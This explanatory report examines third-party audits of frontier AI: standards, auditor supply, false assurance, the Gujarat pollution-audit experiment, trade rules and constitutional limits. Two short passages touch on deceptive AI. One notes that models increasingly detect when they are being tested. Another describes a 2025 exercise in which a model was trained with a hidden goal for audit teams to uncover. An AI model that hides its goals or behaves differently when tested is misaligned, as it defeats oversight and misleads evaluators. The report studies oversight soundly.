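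Industry groups can also support outside checks at the federal level while opposing them in the states. TechNet objected to the Illinois audits in May 2026. In July, Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, a bill on evaluating the security risks of AI models, and TechNet responded by calling for a federal framework for such evaluations. A single national standard would spare its members from dealing with separate rules in each state.

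Anthropic also gives a public-interest reason. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei argues that AI is advancing much faster than political institutions usually move. If he is right, a government that waited for a disaster before creating auditors would act too late.

Sceptics suspect that leading developers want rules that smaller rivals cannot afford. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that Amodei's proposals would revive the accusation that Anthropic wants strict rules to lock in its dominance. However, the audit fee alone is unlikely to protect the leading developers from competition. A $1 million audit would cost a developer with $500 million in revenue only 0.2% of that revenue, although this is 100 times the share for a developer with $50 billion, and smaller companies are exempt from the Illinois duty.

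A slow or secretive approval process could protect large developers much better than a known fee, which start-ups can budget for. Start-ups can't prepare for rules that only their larger rivals have seen. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that critics fear the Trump administration's unpublished rules may decide which companies get a head start.

Anthropic has also proposed rules that would constrain itself. Its June framework includes a system for rating and assigning evaluators, so that developers could not choose a lenient one, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. This proposal is hard to explain as a plan to burden only smaller companies. However, Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that, for now, Anthropic pays its own evaluator.

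Anthropic's support has not always extended to particular tests. In September 2026 it declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026).

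## Why lawmakers and regulators hold back

Most AI laws give outsiders no right to examine a model, even though governments have no AI trade secrets of their own to lose. The usual reasons are practical. There is no agreed standard to audit against, few people can do the work, agencies lack the staff to follow up, and a weak audit might wrongly reassure the public. Many officials would also rather make companies publish more information or have the government test models. Trade agreements and the US Constitution also limit audit laws, but leave a good deal of room for them.

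### No agreed standard

AI evaluators mostly lack settled rules like those financial auditors use. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues report in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) that neither the criteria nor the institutions for certifying AI evaluators exist yet. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) describes the business of checking AI systems as fragmented and largely ad hoc.

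Auditing standards are more developed for a company's procedures than for its models. ISO/IEC 42006, an international standard from 2025, sets requirements for firms that audit how a company manages its AI. No comparable standard covers how to measure whether a model would help someone build a weapon, and existing tests go out of date quickly. Many frontier models now score so highly on routine cybersecurity tests that the results barely distinguish them, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). Models are also getting better at detecting when they are being tested.

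Harder tests are expensive. A client asked the evaluation company EquiStamp for a cybersecurity test built on serious, unpublished software flaws, which can cost $50,000 to $100,000 each. Twenty such flaws would cost $1 million to $2 million before any testing began, about what Brundage and colleagues expect a whole audit to cost at moderate assurance.

Evaluators have begun to write rules for their own conduct, such as AEF-1 from the AI Evaluator Forum, whose eight founding members include METR and the research organisation RAND. The EU's AI Office has endorsed AEF-1's key provisions, according to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026). Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, objects that AEF-1's conflict-of-interest check misses recent employment, past consulting and pending job offers. An evaluator could therefore judge a developer that is deciding whether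 to hire her. Lawmakers could fix this weakness with a waiting period, as US law does for some financial auditors who go to work for a client.

Without any standard, the word "independent" can mean very little. The September 2026 accord between President Trump and six AI companies calls for outside assessments but does not define who may conduct them. Two developers could keep the same promise through assessments of very different rigour, warns Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*. (Desai's firm sells accredited AI audits and would gain from stricter rules on who qualifies.)

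The lack of standards is a good argument against requiring auditors to certify that a model is safe, but a weak one against compliance audits.

### How many auditors there are

There is no official count of people who can evaluate a frontier model, and California's registry of AI auditors does not open until 2029. The system cards that developers publish with new models give some idea. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations cited in 75 of these reports. Developers carried out 68% of them internally, leaving about 166 for everyone else, or roughly two per system card. The same few outside organisations appeared repeatedly, and some received money from developers they helped to evaluate.

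The number of auditors needed depends on what the law covers. METR's study of Anthropic took about 27 weeks of one person's work and covered one kind of risk. If ten developers each needed four such studies a year, the work would take 1,080 weeks, or about 23 people working 46 weeks each. This rough estimate leaves out the time needed to develop tests, but it suggests that a law confined to the largest developers would need dozens of experts, not thousands. The shortage of auditors is a much stronger argument against a rule like New York City's Introduction 2602, which would cover AI systems in general.

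The available experts also resemble each other. Many know the developers' staff socially and share their views about which risks matter, according to a Center for Democracy and Technology analysis cited by Kalkar and colleagues. The Center fears a "monoculture" in which evaluators overlook the same things as the people they check. A law that required teams to include specialists from other fields, such as doctors or disability specialists, would widen the pool, but it would also make each audit harder to staff.

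Testers' access to new models is limited partly because they have no legal right to it. Testers told Axios in July 2026 that they sometimes had days with a new model where they used to have weeks. Several testers often share one connection to the model and soon reach its usage limit. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, said the short deadlines and limited connections arise because companies give access voluntarily, so "you have to stay on their good side".

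### Reports that nobody acts on

An audit report is of little use if nobody has to respond to it. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (November 2026) examined 449 evaluation reports from governments, universities and independent evaluators. The reports contained 179 findings that pointed to a significant risk in a particular company's models. For 154 of these (86%), the paper found no specific and proportionate public response from the company.

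Companies may have fixed more problems than the study counted, because it included only public responses that credited the finding. Policymakers had taken up 40 of a wider group of 211 adverse findings, but only one case involved binding action.

A sceptical lawmaker could conclude that audits are a waste of money, but few, if any, of these evaluators had the legal power to make companies respond. An audit law can require a response. The EU's Digital Services Act, for example, gives companies a month to explain how they will follow an auditor's recommendations.

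The agency would still need people to read those explanations. New York City's department missed potential violations in audits that anyone could download, and a frontier AI report would be much harder to assess than a table of impact ratios. Agencies may also not want warnings they cannot handle, because they would share the blame if an official left one unread and an accident followed. This is only a guess, since officials do not give it as a reason.

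### False assurance

A bad audit can do harm if people trust it. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit rating agencies to rate their securities and could go to another agency if they disliked the rating. Kalkar and colleagues describe how risky mortgage securities got top ratings, which investors relied on until the housing market collapsed. AI developers that choose their own auditors can shop around in the same way.

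An accurate audit can mislead too. If an auditor checked only whether a medical chatbot kept patients' data secure, a hospital might read "independently audited" as a judgement on the chatbot's medical advice.

The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) sets out eight conditions for effective assessment. It warns that a badly designed system could overlook the most important causes of risk, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect companies more than the public. It cites New York City's hiring law, which was apparently too narrow to change employers' practices much.

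A careless audit can do more harm when the law rewards companies for passing. Connecticut created a pilot programme in May 2026 in which up to five approved independent verification organisations (IVOs) will assess AI systems, and companies that pass can cite the result in their defence in civil lawsuits. The federal Great American AI Act draft would protect IVOs from lawsuits except in cases of wilful misconduct. If one law did both, a person harmed by a carelessly audited product would have a weaker case against the developer and usually none against the auditor.

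Kalkar and colleagues suggest two remedies. Each public statement would specify which version and uses the auditor examined and what the auditor left out. Auditors could also conclude that they had too little evidence to decide. Otherwise, a company might pass by withholding evidence against it. Even public auditors can fail to get the data they need. Michigan's auditor general asked for data on the state's automated unemployment system, but the agency in charge depended on an outside contractor and did not supply complete, credible data on time.

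The objection that outside audits can give false assurance also applies to not requiring them, because the public must then rely on developers' statements about themselves. The objection is also weak against giving researchers or civil society a right to audit. A researcher who tests a chatbot for bad medical advice publishes her findings and does not issue a certificate that the company can advertise.

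### Disclosure and the state's own testers

Disclosure is easier for governments to require than auditing, because a state can order companies to publish their safety plans without licensing auditors or protecting confidential information. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) explains that California began with disclosure, New York added an oversight office, and Illinois added audits.

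Singer and colleagues defend this gradual approach with what they call an evidence dilemma. If lawmakers act too early, they may entrench bad rules, but if they wait, they leave people exposed to serious risks. California's SB 53 is meant to produce the evidence for better rules later, though that evidence comes from the companies themselves. The dilemma is a reasonable case for starting with disclosure, but it is hardly a reason to reject a right of access, which would produce evidence too.

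Government testers avoid some problems with private auditors. They can use classified knowledge about weapons, and the state does not have to decide which firms to trust with a developer's secrets. Developers may also supply versions of their models with weakened safeguards under CAISI's May 2026 agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026).

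A public body can also learn quickly. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) found no record that the EU's AI Office ran any tests in an international exercise in February 2025, but the office ran its own cybersecurity evaluations in the next exercise that July.

A government that wants its AI industry to beat China's, or that buys the models itself, has reasons to be lenient with developers. Government testing can also be as secret as the developers' own. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (September 2026) urged President Trump to publish the framework for federal model reviews. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have exposed federal agencies to more partisan influence and made neutral technical oversight harder. It proposes a federal clearinghouse to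 accredit private auditors and assign them to developers.

### Whether the law or the auditors should come first

Critics of audit mandates want qualified auditors and settled standards to exist before a law requires audits. Supporters reply that firms will not train auditors, and nobody will pay to write standards, until a law creates demand for audits. If both are right, there will be neither a law nor auditors, because each depends on the other coming first.

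The history of financial auditing supports the view that lawmakers can require audits before standards exist. US laws of 1933 and 1934 led to compulsory independent audits of public companies before the profession had formal auditing standards. In 1938 investigators found that the drug company McKesson & Robbins had reported millions of dollars of nonexistent inventory in warehouses its auditors had never visited. The profession then made checking inventory a standard part of an audit. However, the United States already had many trained accountants in 1933, and AI evaluation has no workforce of that size.

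More recently, the Digital Services Act's yearly audit requirement created a market for auditors almost immediately, and large accounting firms took much of the work. But Bekavac and Palmieri complain that the auditors mostly checked procedures, so the quality of audits seems to have lagged well behind the supply of auditors.

Demand for audits can also come from customers. Desai describes a new service that combines a well-established security audit with technical tests of AI agents, repeated every quarter. Businesses pay for this because a faulty agent could hurt them. They have less reason to pay for tests of whether a model would help a stranger make a virus, since most of the harm would fall on other people. Customers will probably create a market for checking products sooner than one for checking catastrophic risks.

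The circular argument therefore justifies delaying a mandate better than it justifies having none. A law can set a later date for the mandate to take effect and fund preparation in the meantime. Illinois gave auditors until 2028. interface's *Position Statement* calls for grants and competitions to build up European assessors. According to Kalkar and colleagues, the FRONTIER AI Act, introduced in Congress in July 2026, would require large developers to be assessed every six months and direct CAISI to develop standards. They recommend adding duties only as methods prove reliable, and warn that a lucrative auditing business could otherwise be reduced to checklists.

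### The Gujarat experiment

An experiment in India tested what happens when factories stop choosing their own auditors. In 1996 a court in the state of Gujarat ordered highly polluting factories to have yearly environmental audits. The order created plenty of auditors, but each factory picked and paid its own.

The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state's pollution regulator to try a different system in 2009 and 2010. They published the results in 2013 as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. They divided 473 plants at random into two groups of about equal size. One group kept the old system. The other had new rules:

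1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee, so the plant could not threaten to withhold the money.
3. Technicians made "back-checks", in which they returned to randomly chosen plants and measured the pollution again.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the back-checks.

Under the old system, auditors reported that about 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates (soot and dust). The figure was about 59% in the researchers' own measurements. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit.

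Under the new rules, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard. Auditors who worked under both systems were more honest under the new one, which suggests that the main problem was their incentives rather than their skill. The plants also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, a modest amount compared with the usual differences between plants. But most of the cuts came from the heaviest polluters, which had good reason to act because the regulator could close a plant.

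The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much each one contributed. In a study published in 2018, the same four economists arranged for the regulator to inspect randomly chosen plants about twice as often as usual, but average pollution hardly changed. Officials had already been using their own judgement to find the worst polluters, so the extra visits mostly reached plants they were unlikely to punish.

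### What the experiment means for AI

Assigning and paying auditors centrally would work in much the same way for AI, because neither depends on what the auditor measures. Kalkar and colleagues propose a compulsory fund that developers pay into and a separate administrator who picks the evaluator. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* also proposes that frontier companies pool the money. The Federation of American Scientists' clearinghouse would rely on fees from companies that opt in. This is weaker because a developer expecting a bad report could stay out.

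Back-checks are much harder to apply to AI models. Two competent technicians who sample the same chimney should get similar numbers, but results from skilled teams testing the same model can differ widely even when both are honest. One team might get instructions for a nerve agent in 2 of 100 attempts, while another with better prompts gets them in 30. A regulator could not tell from the difference alone whether the first team was lenient, unlucky or less skilled.

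| In Gujarat | For a frontier developer | The difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice of auditor | A random choice among qualified firms | Only two or three may know the subject |
| Fixed fee from a central pool | A fee from a fund that every developer pays into | The auditor may still hope for a job at the developer |
| A second measurement | Rereading records, or repeating logged tests on a saved copy of the model | The saved copy may differ from the one in use |
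| A legal pollution limit | The developer's own safety plan | The plan may be weak or vague |
| 473 plants | Perhaps a dozen developers | Re-examining a fifth of the audits would mean two or three a year |

Regulators could partly replace back-checks by testing auditors on cases whose answers the regulators already know. Kalkar and colleagues suggest mixing such cases into evaluators' ordinary work without telling them which ones are tests, as some forensic laboratories do. In a similar test in 2025, Anthropic researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to discover what was wrong with it. Three teams succeeded, but the fourth, which had only black-box access, did not. Such tests would show regulators which auditors miss planted faults, though auditors who find those may still miss natural ones.

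The experiment applies more directly to compliance audits. If an auditor reported that outside experts had tested a model for the promised four weeks, a second auditor could check that claim against the contracts and access logs. The regulator would then need to act on the result, as Gujarat's regulator sometimes did.

### Source code in trade agreements

The trade agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada (USMCA) has been in force since July 2020. Article 19.16 bars each country from requiring access to the source code of a company based in either of the other two, or to an algorithm expressed in that code, as a condition of selling or using the software there.

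A regulator or court can still require the code for a "specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action, or judicial proceeding", as long as it guards against unauthorised disclosure. The agreement also has general exceptions, including one for essential security.

The article protects only companies from another member country, so it does not stop Illinois from requiring an audit of OpenAI. It could apply if Canada audited OpenAI, or if Illinois audited Cohere, a Canadian developer. It also covers only source code and algorithms, so a country can let auditors question staff, read safety records or send a model queries.

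Model weights may not count as source code, because no programmer wrote them, though a company could reply that they are part of an algorithm. It is also doubtful that a yearly audit of every developer counts as a "specific" examination. No dispute panel appears to have settled either question.

The exception names regulators and courts but not private auditors or researchers. If Canada made private auditors' access to source code a condition of sale, the United States could object. Canada would be safer if its regulator demanded the code for a particular inspection and appointed the auditor to help. The article therefore gives governments another reason to prefer state inspection over giving independent outsiders a right to audit.

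Countries can also negotiate looser terms. The CPTPP, a Pacific trade agreement, protects only mass-market software and excludes software for critical infrastructure. In October 2023 the Biden administration withdrew its support for a source-code rule in World Trade Organization talks, saying Congress needed room to regulate technology. Trade agreements played no visible part in the disputes over the California, New York and Illinois audit clauses, which mainly affect American companies.

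### Constitutional limits in the United States

The First Amendment protects companies from some government requirements to speak. Since *Zauderer* (1985), courts have generally let governments require businesses to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about their products. Courts are much more likely to strike down a requirement that a company express an opinion. In 2024 a federal appeals court found that California had probably violated the First Amendment by making online services assess and report whether their designs could expose children to harmful material. The same court blocked parts of a law that made social networks report how they handle categories such as hate speech.

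An audit report on whether a developer ran the tests it promised looks much more like fact than opinion, while a report that its safeguards are inadequate is more open to dispute. Developers could also argue that Illinois's duty to publish a summary of the auditor's criticism forces them to spread views they reject. Courts have not settled how these rules apply to frontier AI audits. Giving an auditor confidential access to records is less of a problem because the company does not have to tell the public anything.

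The Fourth Amendment limits government searches, including those of businesses. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court held that workplace safety inspectors generally need a warrant if the owner refuses entry, although they need less evidence to get one than the police would. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), it held that hotels must have a chance to contest police demands for guest records before a neutral decision-maker. A law that lets a developer challenge a demand before facing a penalty is therefore likely to satisfy the Fourth Amendment.

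The legality of surprise inspections is less certain. The Court allows them in "closely regulated" industries, but in *Patel* it counted only four: liquor, firearms, mining and car junkyards. Courts might also treat a private evaluator whom a state assigns to work inside a developer as a government agent, since in 1989 the Court treated drug tests by private railways under federal rules as government searches. The state would then have to show that the evaluator's permanent presence was reasonable.

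The Constitution also limits how much power Congress can give private bodies. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Court struck down a law that let some coal producers set binding wages and hours for others. But in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), it upheld a telephone subsidy programme in which a private company calculated figures and a federal agency made the final decisions.

A federal law under which licensed auditors report to CAISI would probably be upheld under these decisions, because CAISI would decide what to do about the findings. A federal law that let a private auditor block a model without agency review would be much more vulnerable to a legal challenge. State laws face separate limits under each state's constitution, and some state courts are stricter than the Supreme Court.
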